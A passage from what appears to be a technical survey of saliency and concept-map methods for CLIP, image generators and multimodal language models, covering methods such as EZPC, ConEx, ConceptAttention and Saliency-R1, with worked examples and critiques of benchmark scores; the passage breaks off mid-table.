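They then trained two matrices that project CLIP's embeddings onto fewer dimensions. The training data were photographs, pictures of written strings, and photographs with an unrelated string written on them. The "learn to spell" projection, with 64 dimensions, brings pictures of strings closer to the matching text and pushes photographs away from their class names. The "forget to spell" projection, with 256 dimensions, was trained to do the opposite. A penalty keeps the directions in each projection close to perpendicular. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for ViT-B/32.

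| Task | CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a photograph | 56.7 | 0.2 | 50.4 |
| Name the object when a string is written on the photograph | 33.0 | 0.1 | 40.6 |
| Match a picture of a real word with its text | 76.3 | 91.9 | 1.4 |
| Match a picture of a nonsense string with its text | 61.9 | 88.2 | 0.1 |

The separation is much cleaner than the others in this section. One projection reads text better than CLIP but can hardly recognize any objects. The other, "forget to spell", recognizes most objects and can hardly read, though it loses 6.3 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Writing on the photograph still lowers its accuracy by 9.8 points, compared with 23.7 for CLIP, perhaps partly because the writing covers some of the picture.

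Materzyńska and colleagues worked with whole-image embeddings, but their projection could also produce maps. If W is the projection matrix, u an image embedding and t a text embedding, then

(Wᵀu) · (Wᵀt) = u · (WWᵀt)

Projecting both embeddings is the same as replacing the query t with WWᵀt, apart from rescaling. Like OSP, the projection removes unwanted directions from the query, but it learns them from examples instead of taking them from a list of words. Using this query with the token decomposition map should reduce the heat on a written "iPad" and keep most of the heat on a real one.

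Two papers from 2026, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, aim to avoid training a projection by finding the parts of the network that recognize text. If a few late attention heads recognize letters, replacing their contributions with averages would weaken a typographic attack, just as removing location heads weakened the influence of backgrounds. A map of those heads' contributions could also show where CLIP detected the letters.

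## Saliency maps that name their evidence

Most of the maps described so far start from a phrase that someone has chosen. To find out why a model called a bird a heron, a reader would have to guess which features mattered and make a map for each one. The map for "heron" helps little, because it doesn't show which property of the highlighted region mattered. Several newer methods start from the prediction instead and identify the concepts that contributed to it. Most also show where in the image the evidence for each concept is.

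### Explaining a prediction through its concepts

Kazmierczak and colleagues built this kind of explanation on CHILI, which splits a concept's CLIP score into an object part and a context part. A concept bottleneck model predicts the class only from concept scores. They trained one on the object parts of the scores and, for comparison, another on the full CLIP scores. The table gives both models' accuracy in percent.

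| Dataset | Full CLIP scores | Object scores |
|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 74.67 | 74.34 |
| ImageNet | 73.55 | 72.80 |
| CUB | 65.05 | 64.90 |

Using only the object scores reduced performance by at most 0.75 points. MonumAI has only 908 images, so the difference there is at most three images. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that context helps a little on MonumAI and ImageNet, and that evidence from the object dominates on CUB. The losses could also be small because the object scores still contain much of the context.

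Accuracy is also weak evidence that the concept scores are correct. On CUB, the object scores barely distinguished images where a concept was visible from those where it wasn't, yet the classifier picked the right species out of 200 for 65% of the images. This could happen if the score for "long tail" depends mostly on the species and very little on whether a tail is visible.

To explain a prediction, Kazmierczak and colleagues use DeepSHAP, a fast way to approximate Shapley values in neural networks. The values here divide the classifier's output among the concepts instead of regions of the image. If the classifier is linear, the share of concept j is

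φⱼ = wⱼ (sⱼ − s̄ⱼ)

where sⱼ is the concept's score for this image, s̄ⱼ is its average score over a set of reference images, and wⱼ is the weight that the classifier gives it. The finished explanation shows the SHAP values and, for each of the five most important concepts, CHILI's object map. The paper includes explanations for ten bird species, among them the orchard oriole, but doesn't measure how accurate or helpful they are.

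### From a photograph to located concepts

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. A linear classifier uses three concepts to decide whether a photograph shows a heron.

| Concept | Object score | Average score | Weight for "heron" | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long beak | 0.09 | 0.06 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Grey wings | 0.08 | 0.07 | 30 | 0.3 |
| White belly | 0.04 | 0.06 | −10 | 0.2 |

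The SHAP values add up to 1.1, the amount by which the output for "heron" exceeds its average. The long beak appears to be the main reason. The object maps divide each score among the parts of the photograph.

| Concept | Head | Body | Reeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long beak | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Grey wings | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| White belly | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

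The map for "grey wings" mainly marks the body, as it should. The map for "long beak" marks the reeds more than the head, so the most important concept in the explanation gets much of its score from the wrong place. Neither a list of concepts without maps nor a single heatmap for "heron" would have shown this.

"White belly" counts in favor of "heron" because its score is below average. But its map shows the little evidence that raised the score, so a reader could easily conclude that the model saw a white belly on the bird and counted it as a sign of a heron. The display therefore needs to show whether each score is above or below average.

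Spreading the SHAP values over the maps would also be a mistake. The SHAP value of 0.6 for "long beak" comes from the 0.03 by which its score exceeds the average, while the map divides its whole score of 0.09 among the patches. The method doesn't determine which patches account for the 0.03.

The steps of the explanation also differ in how well they are supported:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| From concept scores to the class | Calculated from the classifier |
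| From patch tokens to the concept score | Calculated by splitting the image embedding |
| Separating object from context | Estimated from concept masks on other images |
| From a patch token to that part of the photograph | Assumed, although earlier layers mix information between patches |
| From the score to the concept it is named after | Assumed, with detection close to chance on CUB |

### Testing where a concept score comes from

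*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) tests whether concept predictors use the right part of the image. It defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features that is enough to predict the concept. For "long beak", this would be the pixels of the beak. A model respects locality if changes outside that region do not affect its prediction of the concept.

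Raman and colleagues measure this in three ways. Locality leakage looks for the most damaging change possible outside the region:

leakage = average over concepts j of max |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|

Here g(x)ⱼ is the predicted probability of concept j in image x, and x′ can be any image identical to x inside the local region. Neural networks are generally easy to fool with deliberately designed changes, so high leakage doesn't prove that a model relies on the background in ordinary photographs.

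Locality intervention avoids unnatural inputs by using only real images. It compares x with other images in which the concept has the same true value and records the largest difference in the prediction. But the beak can also look different in those images, so a large difference may come from inside the local region, for example because one beak is blurred.

Locality masking covers the concept's own region and, separately, the regions of other concepts that don't overlap with it. Suppose a model gives "long beak" a probability of 0.9. If covering the beak lowers this to 0.8 and covering the feet lowers it to 0.5, the prediction depends more on the feet than on the beak. If the model has good locality, covering the beak should change the prediction a lot and covering the feet should barely change it. This is the most direct of the three tests, although it shares the weaknesses of other masking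 methods.

Raman and colleagues applied the tests to simple generated images as well as to CUB and COCO. In the generated images, each position holds a triangle or a square and the concepts describe which shape is where, so the correct region for each concept is unambiguous. They found that many concept bottleneck models used in practice don't respect locality, and that models can fail even when the training data offer no shortcut. They attribute this to concept predictors that can't always tell concepts apart. The problem therefore isn't limited to CLIP or to misleading backgrounds.

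Using context can be sensible. If reeds hide half of a heron's beak, the rest of the bird is good evidence that the beak is long. Raman and colleagues accept that such correlations can make a concept predictor more accurate, but argue that they make its predictions useless as explanations. If the model predicts "long beak" because it has recognized a heron, then "long beak" can't explain why it recognized a heron.

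Locality-aware training, as in the Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model, is meant to prevent the problem. According to Kazmierczak and colleagues, some concept bottleneck models from before CLIP trained their image encoders with losses that took location into account, and later work fine-tunes CLIP to improve localization. Such training changes the concept scores as well as the maps. If it works, covering the beak should affect the score for "long beak" more than before, and covering the reeds should affect it less. Better overlap between the maps and outlines of beaks wouldn't be enough to show this.

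### A learned concept space for zero-shot predictions

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, explain CLIP's choice between class names without training a separate classifier. Their method, EZPC, learns one matrix A that converts both the image embedding v and the class-name embedding t into a list of concept activations:

c = vA, q = tA, score = Σⱼ cⱼ qⱼ

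The product cⱼqⱼ is the contribution of concept j. Each column of A starts as CLIP's text embedding of a phrase, such as "a red crest on the head", from a list that GPT-3 wrote. The list for ImageNet has 4,751 phrases. One part of the training loss keeps the columns close to the original phrases, and the other, with weight λ, keeps the class probabilities close to CLIP's.

These aims conflict. The table shows results for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on classes used in training and on new classes.

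| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.3% |
| EZPC, λ = 0.01 | 35.8% |
| EZPC, λ = 1 | 68.2% |
| EZPC, λ = 100 | 69.2% |

A large λ almost restores CLIP's accuracy, but Ozdemir and colleagues found unrelated concepts among the top activations at λ = 100, so they used λ = 1 for most datasets. On the full ImageNet, EZPC reached 48.1%, compared with 53.0% for CLIP. EZPC adds only about 0.1 milliseconds per image, whereas SpLiCE solves a new optimization problem for every image.

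EZPC's contributions add up to its own score, vAAᵀtᵀ, which is why Ozdemir and colleagues describe its explanations as faithful by construction. CLIP's score is vtᵀ, and the two scores are equal for every image and class only if AAᵀ is the identity matrix. For CLIP itself, the explanation is an approximation, and the models' similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that they reach a prediction for the same reasons.

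Multiplying the two activations can also promote concepts that aren't in the picture. For an image of the sea, EZPC's top concepts included "a hammock", which was not visible. Suppose "a hammock" has an activation of 0.15 for the image and 0.60 for the word "sea", while "reefs" has 0.22 and 0.40. The contributions are 0.090 and 0.088, so the hammock ranks above the visible reefs because of its stronger association with "sea".

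EZPC's explanation is a list of concepts, but Ozdemir and colleagues also checked where some of them appear in the image. They applied A to features from separate patches and compared the resulting maps with outlines of indigo buntings, which are blue birds. The highest point of the map for "a blue-gray body" fell on the bird in 96.7% of the images. For "a red face", which the species lacks, it did so in 1.7%.

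This is encouraging, especially since Li and colleagues had found reversed maps for CLIP's convolutional encoders too. But the check covers only two concepts and one species. A body fills most of a bird, so the test mainly distinguishes the bird from the background. It can't show whether the map for "long beak" would mark the beak or the whole head. Recognizing that a blue bird has no red face is also easier than recognizing that the tail is hidden on a bird that normally has one.

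### Scoring pieces of the image separately

*Concept Visualization* (Giulivi and Boracchi, 2024) divides the image into crops before CLIP processes it. Every 16 pixels, the method, ConVis, takes two square crops, one 64 pixels wide and the other 128, embeds both with CLIP's ViT-B/32, and averages the embeddings. The encoder receives only the crop, so nothing outside it can affect its embedding. Reeds inside the crop can still raise the score for "heron", and a crop can contain too little of the bird for CLIP to recognize it.

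ConVis describes concepts with definitions from WordNet. This helps with ambiguous words, since WordNet has separate entries for a motor car and a railway car, each with its own definition. CLIP embeds the definition and compares it with the crop. A plain patch of blue sky may have a low similarity to every definition because it contains so little detail, so ConVis uses the concept's rank instead of the similarity itself:

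rank = number of concepts that match the crop less well / number of all concepts

ConVis compares each crop of the image with about 7,000 concepts related to physical objects. If "sky" matches a crop better than 6,930 of the others, its rank is 0.99, even if the similarity is low. For a broad concept such as "fruit", ConVis takes the highest rank among "fruit" and everything WordNet lists under it, including "banana". Each pixel's value on the map is the average rank over the crops that contain it.

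Giulivi and Boracchi tested this score on whole images from six pairs of ImageNet categories, such as birds and hunting dogs. Its AUROC for telling the two categories apart ranged from 0.862 to 0.997. Including the narrower concepts helped most for ungulates and bears, raising the AUROC from 0.743 to 0.956. The definition of "ungulate" alone evidently didn't describe the animals' appearance well.

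Taking the highest rank favors broad concepts, though. If 100 kinds of animal were ranked at random for a crop, the highest rank would average about 0.99. A map for "animal" may therefore be bright even over empty background, so comparing it with a map for a narrow concept can be misleading.

ConVis can make a map for any of these concepts, whether or not a later classifier uses it. The map shows which pieces of the image CLIP associates with a concept when it processes each piece separately. CLIP never does this when it scores a whole photograph, so the map doesn't explain that score. ConVis also takes much more computation than most methods. A photograph with 300,000 pixels requires over 2,300 crops, and a map takes about 4 seconds for "dog" and 14 seconds for the broadest concept.

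### Naming the evidence of other classifiers

CLIP's text encoder can also help explain image classifiers that lack one. Kazmierczak and colleagues list Text2Concept, a 2023 method, among those that use CLIP in concept bottleneck models. It fits a linear map from another image encoder's features to CLIP's image embeddings, so that the converted features can be compared with any phrase. If the encoder ends by averaging a grid of features, the linear map can also be applied at each position of the grid. The dot products of these converted features with the phrase's embedding then average to the value for the whole image, apart from rescaling. But a linear map fitted on whole images may give misleading values at single positions.

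Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, instead give each feature channel of a classifier a meaning. A class activation map is a weighted sum of the channels' feature maps, with Grad-CAM as one way to choose the weights. For each channel, TextCAM finds the images with the strongest and the weakest response and embeds them with CLIP. It then calculates the direction pⱼ in CLIP's space that best separates the two groups. The description of the whole heatmap is

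T = Σⱼ wⱼ aⱼ pⱼ

where wⱼ is the channel's weight in the heatmap and aⱼ its average activation. TextCAM approximates T with a few word embeddings, much as SpLiCE does, and adds a penalty for choosing words with similar meanings.

TextCAM can also split the heatmap by assigning each channel to one of the chosen words and making a separate map from each group of channels. Every channel belongs to exactly one group, so the maps add up to the original before any rescaling. In one example, the words "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" highlighted different parts of an American egret. The only evidence for these separate maps is examples. Since every channel must be assigned to a word, a channel that responds to something the words don't describe will still appear under one of them.

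In a controlled experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether TextCAM's words identify the right property. They generated pictures of red and blue cubes and balls and trained two classifiers on the same features, one to recognize shape and the other colour. The two classifiers' Grad-CAM maps were almost identical, since both marked the object. TextCAM's top word was correct for all 100 test images per classifier. For a red ball, it was "ball" for the shape classifier and "red" for the colour classifier.

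This is the clearest evidence that words can provide information that a heatmap lacks. But the task was easy, because TextCAM chose from only six words and the pictures showed little besides what those words described. The photographs that activate a channel most strongly share more than one property. If a channel responds to reeds, many of those photographs may also show herons. Because CLIP embeds each image as a whole, the channel could then get the name "heron" even though its heat lies on the reeds.

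The researchers also trained a shape classifier on pictures in which colour usually predicted shape. Switching off 175 of its 2,048 channels raised accuracy from 75.7% to 84.3% on pictures without this correlation. But they used a separate colour classifier to choose the channels, so the experiment doesn't test TextCAM's own labels.

### Building concepts from image segments

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) learns each concept from the relevant part of an image, which reduces the risk of naming a channel after the concept's surroundings. It is designed to explain existing image classifiers without retraining them.

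GPT-4o first lists visual attributes for each class, such as "long sharp beak" and "s-shaped neck" for the green heron. Grounded SAM, which combines Grounding DINO with the Segment Anything Model, then looks for each attribute in images of the class and outlines it. ConEx keeps concepts that appear in at least 15% of the images and cover the object with an average IoU of at least 20%. This left 348 concepts for CUB. For ImageNet, the paper reports 3,602 in its main results but 4,602 in a test of the same thresholds.

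Next, ConEx takes 100 segments that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts. It passes each through the classifier, hiding the rest of the image at every layer. The difference between the average features of the two sets is the concept's direction. Nobody has to pick example images by hand, but the method depends on the language model to propose the right concepts and on the segmenter to find them.

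To locate the concept in a new image, ConEx averages the direction over positions, which leaves one number dₕ per channel, and computes

presence = ReLU( Σₕ dₕ Fₕ )

where Fₕ is the feature map of channel h. This is Grad-CAM's formula with the concept direction in place of the gradients, so it shows where the concept appears to be, whether or not it affected the prediction. ConEx then rescales the presence map and multiplies it by the relevance that layer-wise relevance propagation assigns to the same channels and positions for the predicted class. The result is bright only where the concept seems to be present and the region also mattered to the classifier.

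Suppose one channel responds to yellow and another to curved edges, and the direction for "yellow beak" is (0.6, 0.1). A beak with responses of 0.9 and 0.7 gets a presence value of 0.61. A yellow leaf with responses of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.55, almost as much. If the leaf has little relevance to the class, multiplying by relevance removes most of its heat.

The name "yellow beak" is partly an assumption. In the example, the direction mostly represents yellow, because ConEx compares yellow beaks with segments of other concepts, and few of those are likely to be beaks of another colour. The heat on the beak therefore doesn't show whether its colour or its shape mattered. Comparing yellow beaks with black ones would be a better test.

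ConEx combines the concept maps into one, weighting each by the relative drop in the class probability when ConEx blanks out that concept's region. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the weight is 0.25. As with other masking methods, two concepts that occupy the same region can both get credit for it.

Learning directions from segments rather than full images seems to help. Elisha and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each direction and held-out segments of its concept. The average was 0.68 for directions learned from segments and 0.59 for those learned from full images. The held-out segments came from the same segmenter, so its consistent mistakes wouldn't lower the score.

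They also tested whether the concepts improve ordinary heatmaps, by revealing pixels in the order the map ranks them and scoring how quickly the class probability rises. Grad-CAM's score rose from 54.9 alone to 58.7 when used within ConEx. ConEx with layer-wise relevance propagation scored 59.2.

These results support the maps overall, but ConEx can still leave out important evidence. Its concepts have to cover the object, so there may be no concept for the background. If the classifier recognized a water ouzel from the water, the multiplication would remove the heat on the water. Elisha and colleagues consider it a strength that ConEx excludes such spurious correlations, but this can hide what the classifier relied on.

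ConEx also can't yet make these maps for vision transformers, which most CLIP-style models use. It can calculate concept directions for these transformers by averaging the patch tokens inside each segment at a middle layer. But Elisha and colleagues consider locating the concepts in a new image an open problem, because attention mixes information from different patches.

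## Concept maps from image generators, multimodal language models and segmenters

Image generators, multimodal language models and segmenters (models that outline objects) all connect words with regions of an image, so they can produce concept maps, some of them sharper than CLIP's. CLIP can be trained without locating anything in an image, but an image generator has to link each word to its own part of the picture to draw a heron beside a boat.

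### ConceptAttention

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, guided by a text prompt. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) uses Flux, a diffusion transformer that processes image patches and prompt words in the same attention layers. The attention weights between a patch and a word already give a rough map, but only for words in the prompt, and adding a word to the prompt changes the picture.

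ConceptAttention solves this with extra tokens that read from the image without affecting it. The user lists some concepts, such as "heron", "reeds" and "sky", and a text encoder turns each one into a concept token. In every layer used for the map, the concept tokens go through the matrices that Flux learned for prompt words. They attend to the image patches and to one another:

o_c = softmax(q_c [k_x, k_c]ᵀ) [v_x, v_c]

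Here q, k and v are queries, keys and values, x stands for the patches and c for the concepts. The patches and prompt words never attend to the concept tokens, so adding these tokens doesn't change the image. The rest of the layer updates the concept tokens as if they were prompt words, which prepares them for the next layer.

Each patch also has an attention output, o_x. The method takes its dot product with every concept's output and applies a softmax over the concepts:

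map = softmax(o_x o_cᵀ)

It then averages the maps from the last 10 of 18 layers. If a patch has dot products of 3 with "heron", 2 with "reeds" and 0 with "sky", its values on the three maps are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Without "reeds" on the list, its value for "heron" would be 0.95, so the map depends on which other concepts the user includes. In their tests, Helbling and colleagues listed the correct class along with fixed background concepts such as "grass" and "sky".

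A real photograph needs some preparation, because Flux works on compressed, noisy images. An autoencoder first compresses the photograph into a smaller grid of numbers, x₀. The method then mixes in random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

The method collects the attention outputs as Flux processes the noised image. Maps were better with a moderate amount of noise, at timestep 500 of 1,000, than with a nearly clean image.

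The main ablation changed what the concept tokens could attend to. The scores are for ImageNet images with outlined objects.

| Concept tokens attend to | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.7 |
| Other concepts only | 34.9 |
| Image patches only | 62.0 |
| Both | 71.0 |

The concepts' attention to the image matters most, but their attention to one another adds another 9 points. Helbling and colleagues suggest that this second kind of attention keeps the concept tokens from all representing the same thing. In a second ablation, maps made from attention weights instead of attention outputs scored only 59.9.

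Each concept has to be a single token, so Helbling and colleagues shortened names such as "Maltese dog" to "dog". These results therefore don't show how well the method would locate a phrase such as "long beak".

### Tracing a generated word to the image

A multimodal language model receives an image as a series of visual tokens, followed by text, and writes its answer one token at a time. To choose the next token, it takes the dot product of the latest text token's final state h with the output vector w of each vocabulary entry. This product, h · w, is the entry's logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

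The simplest map for a generated word compares the same output vector with the state zⱼ of each visual token:

Mⱼ = zⱼ · w

This technique, called the logit lens, is the counterpart of CLIP's patch-text similarity map. It has a similar weakness, because the model predicts the word from h alone and never computes these products.

The maps also carry traces of earlier words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on CLIP Surgery, found that the map for "fork" lit up areas belonging to "plate", which came earlier in the caption. Their paper *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* averages the maps of earlier words, giving more weight to those more closely related to the current word. It then scales this average to best fit the current map and subtracts it.

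For example, suppose a caption mentions a heron and then reeds. The map for "reeds" has values of 0.30 on the bird and 0.40 on the reeds, and the map for "heron" has 0.40 and 0.10. The "heron" map best fits the "reeds" map when multiplied by 0.94, and subtracting the scaled map from the "reeds" map leaves −0.08 on the bird and 0.31 on the reeds. The method sets the negative value to zero, so the bird disappears from the "reeds" map. If the model used the bird as evidence for "reeds", this step hides that.

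*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) appears to produce the strongest maps of this kind from 2025 or 2026. The method transforms the image in several ways to shift the patch boundaries, makes a map each time, and averages the results. It also subtracts a map of the earlier words, but gives more weight to the words least related to the current one, which reverses the earlier method's rule. On COCO captions, it raised the score of Qwen2-VL-2B's maps from 39.1 to 44.5. This score combines how well the maps overlap the outlines of named objects with how little heat they show for words such as "the".

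Li and colleagues acknowledge that such scores measure a map's plausibility, not its faithfulness. They argue that altering the image is not a valid test for these models because the generated text changes too. A later study of reasoning models avoided this problem by keeping the original answer and measuring how much less likely it became after the image was altered.

### Twenty attention heads as pointers

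A map can also come from the attention heads that carry visual information into the model's answer. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for these heads using pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a wolf howling at the sun. Given only the text "The wolf is howling at the", LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture added, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%.

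Ortu and colleagues projected the output of each of LLaVA-NeXT's 1,024 attention heads onto the vocabulary and selected the 20 that most consistently favored the word matching the picture. At the last token, these 20 heads gave about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with an average of 22% for all heads. The attention weights of the selected heads form the map.

To test the map, the researchers set the most-attended visual tokens to zero. As they removed more tokens, the share of cases in which the model preferred the common-sense word rose from 27% to about 80%, with most of the increase coming from the first 10% to 30% of tokens. Removing tokens chosen by gradients had a weaker effect, and removing random ones had little. This is direct evidence that the answers depended on the marked regions.

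They also compared the maps with outlines of the unexpected object in 20 images. The table gives the median ratio of the average value inside the outline to the average outside it.

| Map | Gemma 3 | LLaVA-NeXT |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | 4.41 | 2.05 |
| Gradients | 1.74 | 1.88 |
| Random heads | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The sample is small, and a segmentation model, SAM 3, drew the outlines. Results also varied widely between images. For a quarter of them, the ratio for Gemma 3's selected heads was 1.09 or less, so the object was hardly brighter than the background.

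These heads seem to matter mainly when the picture conflicts with what the model has learned. When Ortu and colleagues blocked the heads' attention to the image in an ordinary test of whether objects were present, accuracy stayed at 84% for Gemma 3 and 87% for LLaVA-NeXT, so the heads aren't general pointers to objects.

### Saliency-R1: training on the map

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, used the contributions of all heads. They split a word's logit in the same way that the token decomposition map splits a CLIP score, with the word's output vector in place of the text embedding:

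cⱼ = Σₗ,ₕ αⱼˡʰ Wˡʰ zⱼˡ⁻¹ · w

The attention weight α and the matrix W have the same meanings as in that decomposition, and j is now a visual token. The map shows the positive contributions. It omits the MLP blocks and indirect effects, but needs no extra pass through the model.

Gong and colleagues tested these maps on Qwen2.5-VL-3B by measuring the log-likelihood of its original response, rescaled so that the full image scores 100 and a blank one scores 0. Removing the highest-ranked 5% of pixels lowered the score to 71.0 with their map and 83.9 with Li and colleagues'. Adding the top 15% of pixels to a blank image raised it to 14.4 with their map and 23.5 with Li and colleagues'. Gong and colleagues' decomposition was therefore better at finding pixels that the response needed, but worse at finding a small set that could support the response alone.

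Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so visual evidence can reach the answer through those steps. Saliency-R1 accounts for this by multiplying the attention weights from image to reasoning by those from reasoning to answer. If a reasoning token attends to a patch with weight 0.2 and the answer attends to that token with weight 0.5, the product is 0.1. The method sums these products for each patch over all reasoning tokens and uses the totals in place of α.

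This procedure, which Gong and colleagues call heuristic, resembles rollout but multiplies weights from the same layer. Information moves only one step per layer, so the product doesn't describe a path the model can use. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports that existing methods follow only some of the paths through the reasoning and so underestimate the image's influence. The written reasoning may also not have produced the answer. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) found that it can be an after-the-fact justification that gives the visual evidence too little weight.

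Saliency-R1 then uses the map to train the model. Its 8,080 training questions come with boxes around the relevant part of the image, and each response is rewarded with the share of its map's total heat that falls inside the box. A correct answer and the right format each add one point. The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If two correct, well-formatted responses have 40% and 20% of their heat in the box, they earn 2.4 and 2.2, so training favors the first.

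For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of heat inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1%. With the same kind of training but no map reward, it reached 25.3%. Adding the reward also improved average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 1.5 points. More than half of this gain came from one test, in which the model must find the odd one out in a picture.

### Whether the trained maps can be trusted

Training a model to make its map match human boxes could change the map without changing what the answer depends on. Suppose the attention heads learn to add 2 to the logit for "camera" from patches inside the box, and an MLP block learns to subtract 2. The two effects cancel, but the map would still show strong evidence in the box because it leaves out MLP blocks. Earlier layers could also copy background information into the tokens inside the box, so the map would attribute that information to the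 box. DEAL, which trains CLIP to produce distinct maps for different features, has a similar risk.

The gain in accuracy is some evidence that the training did more than improve the maps' appearance. Gong and colleagues also tested this by adding two levels of noise to either the relevant region or the background. They reported that noise in the relevant region harmed the trained model more than the original model, while background noise harmed the trained model less.

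The first result suggests that the trained model relies more on the relevant region. The second doesn't follow from the accuracies. Across the four conditions, the original model lost between 6.9 and 20.3 points compared with clean images, and the trained model lost between 8.0 and 25.5. The trained model lost at least as much as the original in every condition. It was still more accurate with background noise, but it was also more accurate on clean images.

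The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the map reward, because the trained model had other training too. A better control would be a model trained the same way without that reward. The deletion test used a model that hadn't been trained on maps, so it doesn't show whether maps become more or less faithful after that training. Repeating the test before and after the training would show this.

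### SAM 3

In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) trained a model directly to outline every object in an image or short video that matches a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat". The model also accepts example boxes, but it isn't designed for long descriptions or questions that require reasoning.

SAM 3 encodes the image and the phrase with Perception Encoder, a contrastive model like CLIP. The image tokens then attend to the phrase, and a set of learned queries searches the result for objects. Each query produces a box, a mask and a score for how well its object matches. A separate presence token estimates whether the concept is in the image at all, and the final score is the product of the two:

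score = P(concept is present) × P(this object matches, given that the concept is present)

This separates deciding whether there is a heron from finding where it is. If the presence token gives "heron" a probability of 0.1, even a region with a match score of 0.9 gets a score of only 0.09. In an ablation, adding the presence token raised the measure of correct presence decisions from 0.77 to 0.82, but the localization score fell from 65.4 to 63.4.

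The training data include 5.2 million images with 4 million different phrases, checked by people and AI models. They also include hard negatives, phrases for plausible things that aren't in the image. In another ablation, including up to 30 hard negatives per image raised the presence measure from 0.44 to 0.68 and hardly changed localization. Liu and colleagues' altered captions reduced CLIP's hallucinations in a similar way.

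Carion and colleagues' main score multiplies a localization score by the presence measure, a correlation that is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for chance. On the part of their benchmark where three people annotated every phrase, SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with 24.6 for the best earlier system and an estimated 72.8 for people. On LVIS, an older dataset with many object categories, SAM 3 reached a mask average precision of 48.5, up from the previous best of 38.5.

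### Finding a concept and explaining a score

SAM 3 can outline a heron more precisely than any patch-based map, but its outline doesn't show why a CLIP model gave the photograph a high score for "heron". Replacing the CLIP model's weights with random numbers would completely change its scores, but SAM 3's outline and a map from Flux would stay the same. Both could mark the bird even if the CLIP model had recognized the heron entirely from the reeds.

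Maps from multimodal language models can help explain the words those models generate, but they don't explain a CLIP score either. LLaVA, for example, uses a CLIP image encoder, but it takes the patch tokens as input instead of the final image embedding and never computes the score.

An outline can still help to interpret an attribution map. In the earlier three-patch example, the patch showing the bird contributed 0.06 of the total CLIP score of 0.15 for "heron". A segmenter could identify that patch, and the decomposition would then show that only 40% of the score came from the heron.

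## How the methods compare as explanations

Comparing the methods requires separate tests for localization, faithfulness and human understanding. A saliency map can locate a heron in a photo without showing what raised the CLIP score, and a map that does show this can still fail to help the person looking at it.

### Overlap with outlined objects

The most common test of localization uses ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 ImageNet images in which people have outlined the object. The table gives mIoU scores from the four papers that introduced the token decomposition map, LeGrad, CHILI and ConceptAttention. Partial LRP applies layer-wise relevance propagation only to the last layer.

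| Method | Gandelsman and colleagues | Bousselham and colleagues | Kazmierczak and colleagues | Helbling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 33.57 | 33.57 | 33.57 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 40.71 | 40.71 | 40.71 | 57.94 |
| Rollout | 40.64 | 40.64 | 40.64 | 55.42 |
| Raw attention | 43.83 | 43.83 | 43.83 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 44.50 | 44.50 | 44.50 | 40.82 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 47.47 | 47.47 | 47.47 | 61.95 |
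| Token decomposition map | 54.50 | 40.26 | 57.14 | 54.50 |
| LeGrad | – | 58.66 | – | – |
| CHILI | – | – | 60.22 | – |
| ConceptAttention | – | – | – | 71.04 |

ConceptAttention has the highest score, but its maps come from the image generator Flux, so they can't explain a CLIP score. In the first three columns, CHILI and LeGrad score highest among the CLIP maps.

A score of 40 means very little on this test. When Bilgiç and colleagues gave LeGrad a random class that wasn't in the picture, the map still scored 40.9. High scores don't prove that a map responds to the phrase either. In Helbling and colleagues' comparison, the attention map of DINO, which takes no text, scored 69.44. Most of these images show one central object, so a method can score very well by separating foreground from background.

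Each of the six older methods has the same score, to two decimal places, across the first three columns. Three teams running the methods independently would be unlikely to get identical scores, so they probably reused one set of results. The new methods may therefore have been tested with a different encoder or cut-off from the older methods they appear to beat.

The papers also attribute the 47.47 score to different methods. Gandelsman et al. cite Chefer, Gur and Wolf's extension of LRP to transformers. Bousselham et al. and Kazmierczak et al. cite the same researchers' later method, which multiplies attention by its gradient. Bilgiç et al. reported 48.7 for the later method and 44.7 for Grad-CAM, both close to the shared values, which suggests the later method is the correct attribution.

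The last column is harder to reconcile with the others because it gives the LRP extension a score of 61.95, higher than CHILI's. Helbling and colleagues label the rows for the older methods as CLIP results, but they mention that Chefer, Gur and Wolf had compared the same methods in an earlier paper. The scores may come from that paper and be for a different vision transformer. If they are for CLIP, an older method locates objects better than CHILI.

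### Why one map has three scores

The token decomposition map scored 54.50, 40.26 and 57.14 in the three papers that appear to have run it. The other two measures vary much less.

| Paper | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
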